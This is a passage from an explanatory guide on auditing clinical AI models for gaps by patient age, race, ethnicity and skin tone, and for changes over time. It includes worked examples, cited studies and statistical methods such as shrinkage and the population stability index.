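| Over 55 | 26.6% | 0.861 | 0.770 |
| Gap between best and worst | | 0.053 | 0.040 |

Both gaps are statistically significant, so unequal numbers alone do not explain why younger women got worse outlines. The scores for the software's outlines are probably too high, because the experts started from those outlines and changed them only where necessary.

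The women came from four collections with different scanners and dates, so differences between collections might have explained the age gap. Parikh and colleagues tested this with a regression that included both age group and collection. Collection affected the scores, but the age effect remained highly significant, and its size varied between collections. The model is somewhat worse for younger women on average, but age explained only about 1% of the variation in scores between individual women, so it is a poor predictor of how good any one woman's outline will be.

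Overlap scores did not differ significantly between ethnic groups, but the distance between the edges of the two outlines was significantly worse for Asian women, who made up 5.7% of patients. Adjusting for the collection removed 64% of the ethnic effect on edge distance but only 6% of the effect on overlap. Parikh and colleagues call the overlap effect intrinsic, which is a strong claim for a difference that was not significant. Pooling the collections could also hide a gap. The rate of high-scoring outlines differed by 3 percentage points between ethnic groups overall, but by 10 points within I-SPY 2.

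Parikh and colleagues later looked for the cause of the age gap in further experiments on the same scans. When they gave each age group the same number of easy and hard cases, the gap narrowed only from 0.040 to 0.036. Tumours in the younger women were on average 66% larger, which should have helped, since Garrucho and colleagues found that models outline large tumours more accurately than small ones. Tumour shape does not obviously explain the gap either, since roundness and elongation did not differ significantly between the age groups. Denser breast tissue may still be a cause, but the experiments did not test it directly.

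The MAMA-MIA Challenge, a competition based on the same data, offers some evidence against a general age gap. The organisers tested models from 21 teams on the European patients, split into five age bands. Garrucho and colleagues found no systematic difference between the bands in how well the models outlined tumours. Half of each team's score depended on consistent results across age, menopausal status and breast density, so teams had a reason to close such gaps. But only about 45 of the 516 test patients were under 40. If scores varied as much as they did in the audit, a gap of up to about 0.07 between the youngest and oldest bands could be due to chance, so the challenge could easily have missed a gap of 0.05.

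Neither study provides much evidence about elderly women's scans in the US data. The audit's "over 55" group has 400 women, but at most 31 of them were 70 or over.

### When a model learns age instead of disease

Age can also make a useless model look excellent when it is a confounder, meaning a factor linked to both the image and the label that the model can use in place of the disease. The clearest case is the COVID-19 datasets, described earlier, that combined infected adults with healthy children.

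Suppose a dataset has 1,000 X-rays of adults with COVID-19 and 1,000 of healthy children under five. A model that has learned only to tell adults' chests from children's would get every image right, with an AUROC of 1. Testing it on held-back images would not expose the problem, because those images have the same mix. In a clinic for adults, the model would flag everyone as having COVID-19, and its specificity would be zero.

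Most confounding by age is milder. In MIMIC-CXR, 59% of the images come from people aged 60 or over, who have enlarged hearts more often than younger people. Knowing only whether a patient is 60 or over predicts an enlarged heart with an AUROC of about 0.56, barely better than guessing. The link is also real, since heart disease becomes more common with age. It causes harm if the model relies on age so much that it flags healthy older people and misses disease in younger ones, or if the clinic's patients have a different age mix from the dataset.

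The auditor first counts the patients with and without the condition in each age band. If a band contains only patients with the condition, or only patients without it, a model could learn to use age to tell the two groups apart. The auditor then measures the model's AUROC within narrow age bands. If it is 0.95 overall but close to 0.5 in every band, the model is distinguishing patients by age rather than by signs of the condition.

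### Choosing age bands and testing error against age

Before dividing patients into age bands, the auditor should check that the ages are correct. Each age should be the patient's age on the day of the scan, not at the first visit or when the curators released the data. In the headers of medical image files, a letter after the number gives the unit, so "018M" means 18 months. Software that drops the letter records an 18-month-old as an 18-year-old.

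The auditor then sets the age bands before seeing any results, dividing them at ages where the body, the disease or its treatment changes. Children need narrow bands because they change quickly. The international guideline on testing medicines in children separates newborns, infants up to 23 months, children aged 2 to 11, and adolescents. For the X-ray model, which the hospital will use only on adults, reasonable bands are 18 to 39, 40 to 59, 60 to 74, 75 to 84, and 85 or over. If the ages are top-coded, 85 to 89 can be separated from 90 or over, but the 90-or-over group cannot be divided.

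Suppose that the X-ray model's results for the 1,000 patients with the condition are as follows, with the two youngest bands combined to save space:

| Age of patient | Cases | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 600 | 540 | 90.0% |
| 60 to 74 | 250 | 229 | 91.6% |
| 75 to 84 | 135 | 118 | 87.4% |
| 85 or over | 15 | 8 | 53.3% |
| 60 or over, as a single band | 400 | 355 | 88.8% |

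With a single split at age 60, sensitivity is only about 1 percentage point lower for older patients than for younger ones, so the model would pass the audit. The failure is visible only when the oldest patients have their own age band.

Bands also throw away information, because they treat 75 and 84 as the same age. The auditor should therefore test error against age in years as well. One way is a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an error change with age. Among the patients with the condition, the model is:

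log odds of a miss = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × age² + b₃ × source

The coefficients b₁ and b₂ describe how misses change with age, and b₃ adjusts for a difference between two hospitals or scanners (with more than two, each extra one needs its own term). The squared term lets the line bend. Without it, a model that fails for both the youngest and the oldest patients could appear to have no age trend, because the two ends would cancel out. The auditor runs the same regression on patients without the condition to look for false alarms, and plots both curves. For the X-ray model, the curve would be almost flat until about 75 and then rise steeply, but its height at the oldest ages would be very uncertain because there are only 15 cases there. The auditor should leave top-coded ages out of the regression, because 91 may stand for any age from 90 to 105, and report those patients as a separate band.

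If errors still rise or fall with age inside a band, the band is too wide and combines patients who need separate results. The auditor can also split the band at an age chosen in advance, and if the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, they should stay separate. For example, splitting "60 or over" at 85 gives a sensitivity of 90.1% for the younger patients and 53.3% for the older ones, where the model missed 7 of 15 cases. If it missed one case in ten at every age, it would miss seven or more of those 15 only about 3 times in 10,000.

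An age band is also too wide if the mix of ages within it differs between the dataset and the clinic. In the dataset, 300 of the 8,000 patients aged 60 or over (about 4%) are at least 85. If half of the hospital's current patients are 60 or over, about 12% of that group are at least 85. The model's sensitivity for the band would then fall from 88.8% in the dataset to about 86% in the clinic, even though the model had not changed.

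## Checking race, ethnicity and skin tone

A hospital can calculate a patient's age from a birth date, but it has no similar way to determine race. The recorded race depends on who answered the question, which options the form offered and when the hospital asked. An auditor therefore has to find out what the race field measures before using it to look for gaps.

### What each attribute can show

People often use race, ethnicity, ancestry and skin tone interchangeably, although they describe different things and answer different questions.

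| Attribute | What it describes | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Race | The group a society places someone in, largely by appearance and family origin | Do Black patients wait longer for a scan than White patients? |
| Ethnicity | Shared origin, culture or language | Does the model miss more disease in Vietnamese patients than in Korean ones? |
| Ancestry | Where someone's forebears lived, and the gene variants inherited from them | Who is more likely to carry the sickle cell gene? |
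| Skin tone | The colour of the skin | Does a pulse oximeter overestimate oxygen more often in darker skin? |

Most US health records follow a federal standard under which "ethnicity" has only two values, Hispanic or Latino and not Hispanic or Latino. A dataset can therefore have a complete ethnicity field that does not distinguish a Vietnamese patient from a Norwegian one.

A dataset may record the race a patient identifies with or the race other people perceive, and the auditor needs to know which. Self-report is the better record of identity. But if the concern is that staff take some patients' pain less seriously, the race that staff perceive may matter more, so a clerk's guess can be useful.

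### How the value gets into the record

The usual recommendation is to let patients report their own race and ethnicity, but front-desk staff often fill in the field from a patient's appearance or surname. Tsalidis and colleagues found that many staff feel awkward asking for this information. In one survey, 28% of patients were also uncomfortable giving it to a clerk.

The resulting errors are large and vary between groups. Tsalidis and colleagues describe a study of patients admitted to two hospitals, who should have had the same race recorded at both. The records usually matched for White and Black patients but seldom for anyone else. At two New York City clinics, 33% and 22% of the patients surveyed identified differently from their registration record. In a New York City health system with 2.5 million patients, 57.9% had no race or ethnicity on record, and 66.5% of those who entered their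 own chose different categories from the ones in their record. Some of that mismatch may arise because patients and staff chose from different lists, but a field that staff filled in is still weak evidence about small groups.

Where the field is blank, researchers may infer a value from the patient's name and address. The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames with census data on neighbourhoods:

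P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

Suppose 60% of people with a patient's surname are White and 40% are Black, and Black Americans are three times as likely as White Americans to live in the patient's neighbourhood. The odds of the patient being White rather than Black are then 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 3, so the patient has a 67% chance of being Black.

*De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) has an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 for White, Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander people. The AUROC is 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, which is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. BISG also puts all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in one group, so an auditor can't use it to split that group.

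The auditor should ask the curators how each value was collected and whether they still have the original answers. If nobody knows, the hospital can ask a few hundred current patients to report their own race and ethnicity, then compare the answers with their records. This measures the error rate in each group, although recording practices may have changed since the hospital built the dataset.

### How a broad category hides a gap

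A correctly recorded value can still be too coarse. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases in the chest X-ray dataset are patients recorded as Asian, and that the registration desk still has the more specific answers those patients gave:

| Patients with the condition | Cases | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 900 | 810 | 90% |
| Asian, as a single category | 100 | 85 | 85% |
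| First Asian group | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Second Asian group | 20 | 13 | 65% |

The model does as well on the first group as on everyone else. The whole gap of 5 percentage points between Asian patients and everyone else comes from the second group, where the model misses about one case in three. With the single category, the auditor sees only the 5-point gap, which is small enough to be due to chance and seems to apply to Asian patients in general. The combined figure of 85% describes neither group and would change with the mix of patients. It would be 77.5% at a clinic where the two groups had equal numbers of cases.

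The second group has only 20 cases, so its Wilson interval is wide, from about 43% to 82%. But if the model's true miss rate were the same in both groups, a split as uneven as 8 misses in 80 and 7 in 20 would occur about once in 100 times. That justifies a larger test on new patients.

There are good reasons to expect such differences. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) used a US survey in which 11.2% of Asian Indian adults had diabetes, compared with 8.4% of those in its "other Asian" group. Income varies even more. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports median household incomes from about $44,000 for Burmese Americans to $119,000 for Indian Americans.

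### The Boston emergency department study

Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, tested how much broad categories hide in real data. They used about 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 patients to the Boston hospital that also supplied the MIMIC-CXR data. Patients could choose a broad category, such as "Asian", or a specific one, such as "Asian - Chinese". This gave 26 groups within four broad categories (White, Black, Hispanic or Latino, and Asian), with patients who gave only a broad answer counted as a separate group within each category.

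The team tested two existing risk scores based on age and vital signs, and three models it trained to predict hospital admission, a return visit within 72 hours, and either death or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. For each outcome, the team measured AUROC, the false alarm rate, the miss rate and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds most of the true cases with few false alarms).

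The team calculated the standard deviation of each measure across the four broad groups and across the specific groups within each. For the trained models, the variation within broad groups was larger than the variation between them in 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, and in some it was more than twice as large. The admission model did worse for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients as a whole, and better for Salvadoran patients. Brazilian patients, whom the hospital categorized as "White", got significantly worse predictions than White patients overall on all three outcomes.

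Small groups produce noisy estimates, which could make the variation inside broad groups look larger than it is. To check this, the team randomly reduced the broad groups to about the size of the specific ones. The variation inside the broad groups was still larger in the same nine combinations.

Some of the variation does not mean the model is worse for a group. AUPRC tends to be higher where the outcome is more common, so a group with a higher admission rate tends to score higher even if the model ranks its patients equally well. AUROC does not depend on the outcome rate, and it showed significant differences less consistently. But a higher miss rate harms patients whatever its cause. Brazilian patients were admitted less often than other White patients, so the model predicted lower risks for them and missed a larger share of those who needed a bed.

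For the admission and critical-illness models, group size was not significantly related to performance, so adding patients from the smaller groups might not have closed the gaps. Movva and colleagues found that the groups also differed in the illnesses patients came in with and in how the same information related to outcomes. For example, triage nurses score urgency from 1 to 5, and in three of the four broad groups the link between that score and later critical illness varied among the specific groups.

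The study covers one hospital, where only a broad category was available for 92% of visits by White patients and 83% of visits by Black patients. Patients who gave a more specific answer may differ from the rest. Black patients who identified as Cape Verdean, African or Caribbean had fewer chronic illnesses than other Black patients, perhaps because more of them were immigrants. An auditor who includes only patients with specific answers may therefore be checking a healthier group.

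### Later studies that split the groups

Two California studies have since split the broad racial and ethnic categories when testing PREVENT, a set of equations US doctors use to estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Au and colleagues followed 542,848 members of a health system in Southern California. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, followed 361,778 primary care patients in Northern California.

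Au and colleagues divided the average predicted risk by the observed rate, so 1 is perfect and anything higher is an overestimate. With the basic equation, the results were:

| Group | Predicted risk ÷ observed rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.84 |
| Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander | 0.86 |
| Asian, as a single category | 1.18 |
| Southeast Asian other than Vietnamese | 1.04 |
| Filipino | 1.06 |
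| South Asian | 1.08 |
| Japanese | 1.23 |
| Vietnamese | 1.23 |
| Chinese | 1.29 |
| Korean | 1.39 |

A predicted risk of 7.5% therefore corresponds, on average, to a real risk of about 5.4% for a Korean adult and 8.7% for a Pacific Islander. Researchers have often put Asian people and Pacific Islanders in one category. Combining them here would give a ratio of roughly 1.15 and hide the underestimate for Pacific Islanders, because there are far fewer of them.

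The equations ranked patients about equally well in most groups. The C index, a version of AUROC for outcomes that occur over time, ranged from 0.74 in Vietnamese adults to 0.81 in Chinese adults, with wide intervals. As with the oldest patients, an auditor who checked only ranking would have missed most of the problem.

Yan and colleagues also found that the equations overestimated risk in Chinese patients, but the two studies' results differ for other groups. In Yan's study, the slope of the calibration line, which is below 1 when predictions are too high, was 0.99 for Asian Indian patients, 0.77 for Filipino patients and 0.73 for Chinese patients. The equation's predictions were therefore clearly too high for Filipino patients in Northern California but nearly right on average for those in Southern California. The teams measured calibration and counted heart disease differently, which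 may explain some of the difference. A result for a group in one health system is a reason to check that group elsewhere, but the size of the gap may be different there.

Splitting a broad ethnic group into subgroups doesn't always reveal a gap. The slopes for Mexican, Puerto Rican and other Hispanic patients were 1.01, 0.95 and 1.04, close to the 1.02 for Hispanic patients as a whole. The Puerto Rican figure is uncertain, though, because it comes from only 44 patients with heart disease.

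"Other" is the hardest category to interpret. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a study by Lucas and colleagues that tested four models for predicting readmission in 112,077 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer. The test compared how often each group got a favourable prediction. The models passed for Black patients and failed only for "Other", which made up less than 6% of the patients and may have included people whose race staff had recorded wrongly. The hospitals could not act on that result without knowing who was in the group.

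### The categories governments use

US hospitals take their categories from a federal standard, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. The 1997 version had five race categories and a separate question about Hispanic ethnicity. OMB replaced it in March 2024 (OMB, 2024). The new version combines the two questions, adds a "Middle Eastern or North African" category and requires agencies to collect more detailed answers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024). Tsalidis and colleagues report that some people objected to the combined question because Afro-Latino patients might feel that they had to choose between "Black" and "Hispanic".

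Agencies originally had five years to comply. In September 2025 OMB extended that deadline by six months, to September 2029, and in December an official confirmed that the administration was reviewing the changes and might not use them (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). OMB (2026) then gave agencies until March 28, 2027 to submit their plans for the change, a year later than before, but kept the other deadlines. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* describes a further retreat by the Census Bureau. The 2024 standard is still officially in force, but it may never replace the old categories.

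Until this is settled, a hospital's old and new records may use different categories. Under the 1997 standard, an Egyptian patient counted as White. If the X-ray hospital adopts the new categories before 2027, its current records will have a Middle Eastern or North African group that the 2012 to 2018 dataset lacks. The representation ratio for that group would be zero, even if the dataset included hundreds of these patients. The auditor should record which version of the standard was used for each value and compare only the categories that both versions share.

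Other countries group people differently. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked one question about ethnic group, with 19 options under five headings. It separated Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese people, whom the US minimum categories merge as "Asian", but put Korean, Filipino and Vietnamese people together under "any other Asian background". Arab people came under "other ethnic group". The older codes in many English hospital records follow the 2001 census, which also listed Chinese people under "other". A Chinese patient could therefore be "Asian" in one English dataset and "Other" in another. A developer who merges datasets by their broad headings will mix groups without noticing.

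A hospital can collect better data without waiting for a government to act. Tsalidis and colleagues recommend that it ask patients before the visit, explain why it wants the information, and offer options that suit the local population. They say each specific option should fit inside a standard category so that the data can still be compared with other hospitals' data.

### Why skin tone needs its own field

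Dermatologists usually describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types, from I (very light skin that always burns in the sun) to VI (very dark skin that almost never does). In the atlas of 1.1 million skin images that Gröger and colleagues assembled, types V and VI make up 5.8% of images but, by the team's estimate, 43.8% of dermatology visits worldwide, a representation ratio of 0.13. Types II and III make up 78.9% of the images. The range of diseases shown on light skin has kept growing as new datasets appear, but the range shown on types V and VI has hardly grown.

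A model predicted nearly all of these skin types, so the 5.8% could be wrong by several points. But if the true share were 43.8%, the model would have had to label at least 87% of the images of dark skin as lighter, so there is very likely a large shortage of them. How much the shortage matters depends on what the tool is for. Many of these archives exist to help detect skin cancer, which is more common in people with light skin, so the worldwide figure is a better reference for a tool that identifies rashes than for one that identifies melanoma.

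Ethnicity is a poor substitute for missing skin tone data because each category covers a wide range of tones. "Hispanic" patients can have any of the six skin types, and "Asian" covers both pale Koreans and dark-skinned Tamils. The substitution also makes the gap in error rates between skin tones look smaller. In an invented example, a pulse oximeter overestimates oxygen in 20% of readings from dark skin and 5% from light skin, a gap of 15 percentage points. If 80% of patients recorded as Black and 10% of all other patients have dark skin, the error rates by race are 17% and 6.5%, and the gap appears to be only 10.5 points.

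The better approach is to record skin tone directly, with a colour chart or a meter, on the part of the body that the device examines. A photograph is a poor substitute because lighting changes how dark the skin looks. Fitzpatrick types describe how skin reacts to the sun, not its exact colour, and two people with the same type can have visibly different skin. None of this is necessary for the chest X-ray model, because skin colour has no obvious effect on an X-ray. The auditor can leave it off the list and give that reason.

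### What noisy labels do to a measured gap

Wrong labels distort the measured gap between groups even when the categories are right. If staff mislabel patients at random, the groups mix and the measured gap shrinks, as with the imputed labels described earlier. If the labelling errors are linked to the model's errors, the measured gap can shrink, grow or appear where none exists.

In their 2024 paper, Wastvedt and colleagues worked out how large the distortion is when an auditor has only probabilities, such as those from BISG. The auditor calculates a weighted miss rate, in which a patient with a 67% chance of being Black counts as 0.67 of a Black patient:

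weighted miss rate = Σ (probability, over missed cases) ÷ Σ (probability, over all cases)

Let w be that rate, m the miss rate for all patients, and g the group's true share of all cases. Let e₁ be the average error in the probabilities among missed cases, and e₂ the average error among cases the model found. In a large dataset:

error in w = [ (1 − w) × m × e₁ − w × (1 − m) × e₂ ] ÷ g

Suppose a model misses 100 of 1,000 cases. One group has 100 of the cases, and the model misses 20 of them, so the group's true miss rate is 20%. The group makes up 20% of the missed cases and 8.9% of the found cases, but the probabilities average 17% among the missed cases and 9.2% among the found cases. The weighted miss rate is then 17%, and the formula gives the error as −3 points. Errors of 3 points or less in the probabilities have cut the gap in miss rates between this group and the other patients from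 11 points to 8.

An auditor can't calculate e₁ and e₂ without knowing each patient's true group, but can try plausible values and report the range of results. In this example, if e₁ is between −3 and +3 points and e₂ is between −0.3 and +0.3, the true miss rate would be between about 14% and 20%.

The team applied the method to a model that predicts osteoporosis, using data on 100,000 women on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. If errors in the inferred race were unrelated to the model's errors, false alarm rates still differed between groups, even with very poor race data. If the errors were perfectly correlated and the race data were very poor, the ranges for all four groups overlapped, so the differences might not have been real. The team considers the first assumption more plausible, because an unusual surname shouldn't affect a prediction of osteoporosis. That is reasonable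 for surnames but less certain for addresses, because people who live where few others share their race may also differ in income and in how often they see a doctor, which affects who gets a diagnosis.

In the team's simulations, a larger sample reduced random error but not the error from inferred labels. Random error was still the larger problem in most simulations, so the first concern with a small group is usually that it has too few cases.

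### When race data arrive late

In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied values that are missing at first and arrive later. They used records from more than 1,000 US primary care practices, with every change dated, and included 5.3 million adults whose race was eventually known. Race arrived late for 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for more than half. The dates show when the information reached a national registry, so some of the delay arose after patients had given their race.

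In one study, patients whose race was recorded late were older, visited more often and were less healthy, so an early audit leaves out many of the sickest people. The researchers audited the first quarter of 2018 twice, first with the data available at the time, when race was known for 59% of patients, and again when it was known for everyone. The early audit underestimated the share of Hispanic patients who had a diabetes blood test by 5.6 percentage points. In Arkansas, it showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 points. For individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10 points. Inferring the missing races from names and addresses did not reliably correct these errors.

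The study measured differences in health and care, not in a model's accuracy, but an audit of a model in use has the same problem because the newest patients are the least likely to have a race on record. The hospital can save the model's predictions, audit each quarter as soon as it ends, and repeat the audit a year or more later. Gosciak and colleagues found that nearly all of the early error had disappeared after three years.

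### Why deleting the field does not remove race

Models can infer race from medical images, so deleting race from the data, as some developers do, does not ensure that a model treats groups alike. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) reported AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for predicting patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. Text has the same problem. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that clinicians' notes about intensive-care patients differed detectably by race, and that these differences led models to make different recommendations.

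A model may be able to infer race without using it to make its predictions. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* advises developers to check whether a model uses hidden racial information as a shortcut for other factors, such as social conditions, and what would happen if they removed that information. They need the race field to do this. Deleting the field would leave any racial information in the images and make it impossible to compare error rates between race groups. The researchers who found different false alarm rates between race groups in two hospitals, for example, needed the field. A hospital can store it securely for audits without including it in the model's inputs.

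### When the groups are too small

The main objection to finer categories is that the results become too unstable to use. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) measured the average of sensitivity and specificity for models that read heart ultrasound scans. The confidence interval was 21 percentage points wide for White patients and between 67 and 100 points wide for the other racial and ethnic groups, and a 100-point interval covers every possible score. The point estimates for those groups are too noisy to report alone, and splitting the groups further would make them noisier.

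Merging the groups gives a steadier figure, but for a mixture of patients, as in the X-ray example. A better answer is to keep the groups separate and let each estimate borrow strength from the others. The simplest way is shrinkage, which pulls a small group's result towards the average:

adjusted sensitivity = (cases found + k × average sensitivity) ÷ (cases + k)

A larger k pulls each group's estimate closer to the average. The auditor estimates k from how much the groups differ, and the more alike they are, the larger it is. With an average of 85% and k = 20, the second Asian group's estimated sensitivity rises from 65% to (13 + 17) ÷ 40, or 75%, while the first group's falls only from 90% to 89%. The second group's interval narrows from 43–82% to about 61–87%.

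The drawback of this steadiness is that, if the model really does find only 65% of cases in the second group, the adjusted figure understates the problem. The adjustment is strongest for small groups, which are often the ones the audit is meant to protect. The result also depends heavily on k, since k = 5 would give 69% and k = 100 would give 82%. Two groups are too few to estimate k well, though the 26 in the Boston study would probably be enough. An auditor should therefore publish the raw counts beside the adjusted figures.

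Wastvedt and colleagues' method for small subgroups, described earlier, borrows differently, using other facts about each patient to estimate which group they belong to. They tested it on a COVID-19 risk model with 3,649 patients. For Black patients it gave a usable estimate of the miss rate, although the model had missed only 11 of them. For the American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who were 1.5% of the total, or about 55 people, the older method gave a miss rate of 100% with no interval. The new method gave a more believable estimate, but its interval ran from 0% to 100%.

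The team also had records of 8,449 other patients from the same health system, but in this case the method gave them a weight of only 0.4% because they did little to improve the estimates. If a group is too small for any of these methods, the auditor can combine records from several years or from several hospitals that use the same categories. If there are still too few cases, the auditor should publish the count and state that the model's performance for that group is unknown.

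## Checking when the data were collected

The X-ray model in the example will read images from 2027 onwards, but it was trained on images taken between 2012 and 2018. No dataset contains future patients, so the auditor measures how much the patients, the disease and the records changed while the hospital collected the data, and whether the model's errors changed with them.

### Three kinds of change

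The patients a tool is used on may change over time. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a tool at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts which patients will have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide within 30 days. In its first year, the tool typically flagged 19 patients for each one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. In February 2021 the hospital began applying it to a much broader group of patients, and the figure rose to 136. The model was the same, and the figure among the original kind of patient was still about 22.

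The condition or outcome a model predicts may become more or less common. At US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, the share of operations followed by an unplanned readmission within 30 days fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023 (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025, *Emerging algorithmic bias*). If nothing else had changed, a model that still predicted the 2013 rate would overestimate the average patient's risk by about a quarter.

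The meaning of recorded values may also change while the field keeps its name. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its official definition moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure in 2016, so "sepsis" in a 2014 record and in a 2018 record may describe different patients. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, so earlier cases appear as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. New tests and devices have a similar effect. For example, a more sensitive test can move patients into a different stage of disease without any change in their health.

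Statisticians call the first change covariate shift and the second prior shift or label shift. The third overlaps with concept shift, which *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) defines as a change in the relationship between the recorded facts and the outcome. A new treatment can also cause concept shift, because patients with the same recorded facts then do better than they used to.

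Different causes can produce the same change in the data but need different fixes. Suppose the X-ray model used to flag 10% of patients and now flags 15%. If the disease has become more common, the extra flags may be right. If the hospital has bought a scanner that makes brighter images, many of them are false alarms, and the images need correcting. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work showing that recalibrating a model for a change in prevalence can make its predicted risks worse when the real change was in the patients or images. The review covers AI for tissue slides, but this finding comes from outside that field.

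### The dates that a check needs

An auditor needs the date of each record, to the month if possible, because many diseases are seasonal. In the VA study, the accuracy of a model that predicted pneumonia after surgery rose and fell with the seasons even though the month was one of its inputs. An auditor who compared a winter with the following summer could mistake a seasonal change for drift. The auditor also needs the dates on which the hospital changed its scanners, software, laboratory tests, diagnosis codes or label definitions. Under STANDING Together, curators should document these dates.

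Privacy measures remove much of the information about when data were collected. The HIPAA safe harbor method keeps only the year of every date connected with a patient. MIMIC-IV, the hospital database from Boston, instead shifts dates into the future, as MIMIC-CXR does. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) explain that all of a patient's dates move by the same random amount. Two tests done on one patient four hours apart therefore stay four hours apart, which matters in intensive care, but two patients admitted in "2130" may really have been admitted years apart.

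To give researchers some idea of the period, the database includes a shifted reference year for each patient and the three-year range in which that year really fell: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016, 2017–2019 or 2020–2022. The MIMIC documentation gives the example of a patient whose reference year is 2153 and whose range is 2008–2010. An admission in 2153 took place between 2008 and 2010, one in 2154 between 2009 and 2011, and one in 2155 between 2010 and 2012. The 2155 admission could therefore belong to either of two published ranges. A researcher who put all of a patient's admissions in the reference range would misdate later ones by years.

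This is enough to compare 2008–2010 with 2017–2019, but not to separate the first months of the pandemic from the two years that followed. An auditor can sometimes narrow the range using an event whose date is known. The Boston hospital switched from ICD-9, a version of the international diagnosis codes, to ICD-10 in October 2015, so an admission coded in ICD-10 must date from then or later.

The same method partly works for MIMIC-CXR, which has no usable calendar year on its own. Its curators shifted each patient's dates by the same amount as in MIMIC-IV, so an auditor can link the two datasets and work out a three-year range for each X-ray. All the X-rays date from 2011 to 2016, so one with a range of 2010–2012 must come from 2011 or 2012.

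### Measuring how much the data changed

The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure that banks use to check whether their loan applicants have changed. If p is a category's share of the old records and q is its share of the new ones, then:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q ÷ p)

Suppose that a hospital's patients fall into three age bands, and that the oldest band has grown:

| Age band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Contribution |
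|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Middle | 45% | 40% | −0.05 | −0.118 | 0.006 |
| Oldest | 30% | 40% | +0.10 | +0.288 | 0.029 |
| Total | | | | | 0.046 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means that the population is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. The index here is 0.046, so the hospital would call its patients stable although the oldest band has grown by a third. Small groups can change even more while the index stays below 0.1. If patients aged 85 or over went from 1.5% of a hospital's patients to 6%, as in the comparison between the X-ray dataset and the hospital's current patients, the PSI would be only 0.064 with two age bands.

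The rule also ignores sample size. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes work by Yurdakul and Naranjo showing that the index value expected by chance depends on the number of records and categories. With three bands and 1,000 patients in each period, the index would exceed about 0.012 by chance only one time in 20, so 0.046 is strong evidence of a real change. With 100 patients in each period, that limit rises to about 0.12, and 0.046 could easily be due to chance. The index becomes infinite if a category exists in only one period, as happens when a hospital adds a new code or ethnic group.

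The Jensen-Shannon distance, which Whitney and colleagues used to compare a dataset with a population, avoids that last problem because it always lies between 0 and 1. For the three age bands it is 0.09. The distance has no agreed threshold either, so an auditor can judge it against the distances between pairs of uneventful earlier years.

Both measures usually look at one attribute at a time, so they can miss changes in how attributes combine. If older women replaced some older men and the same number of younger men replaced younger women, the share of each age group and sex would stay the same. Training a classifier to tell old records from new ones can catch this. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell them apart, and a higher one means something has changed. Using only the three age bands, the best possible AUROC is about 0.56. The auditor can also see which fields the classifier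 relied on. Before training, the auditor should remove fields that reveal the date, such as record numbers, or the classifier will score 1.0 even if the patients have not changed.

The free dashi library automates much of this work for hospital data. It draws a heat map of how often each value appeared in each month, and a second plot that shows each month as a point, with months closer together the more similar they are by Jensen-Shannon distance. Gradual change appears as a trail of points, sudden change as a jump, and seasonal change as a cycle. The library also trains a model on each period and tests it on the others, which shows whether a change in the data affected predictions.

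Fernández-Narro and colleagues ran it on 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain from 2014 to 2025. The models had to predict from the dispatcher's notes whether a life was at immediate risk. The notes changed abruptly at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and storage system, and models trained only on the earliest notes did worst on later calls. In 2020 every model did unusually well, whatever years it had trained on. The team attributes this to lockdown, which reduced the variety of calls and made the task easier. A jump in performance can therefore be a sign of drift and may not last.

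Measures like these show that something changed, but they seldom show what it was. The team found another change in the Valencia notes in March 2020 and could not identify its source. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) points out that the widely used monitoring tools Evidently AI, WhyLabs and NannyML do not separate a change in what the values mean from a change in how often they occur. The auditor has to ask the laboratory, the coding department and the clinicians what changed.

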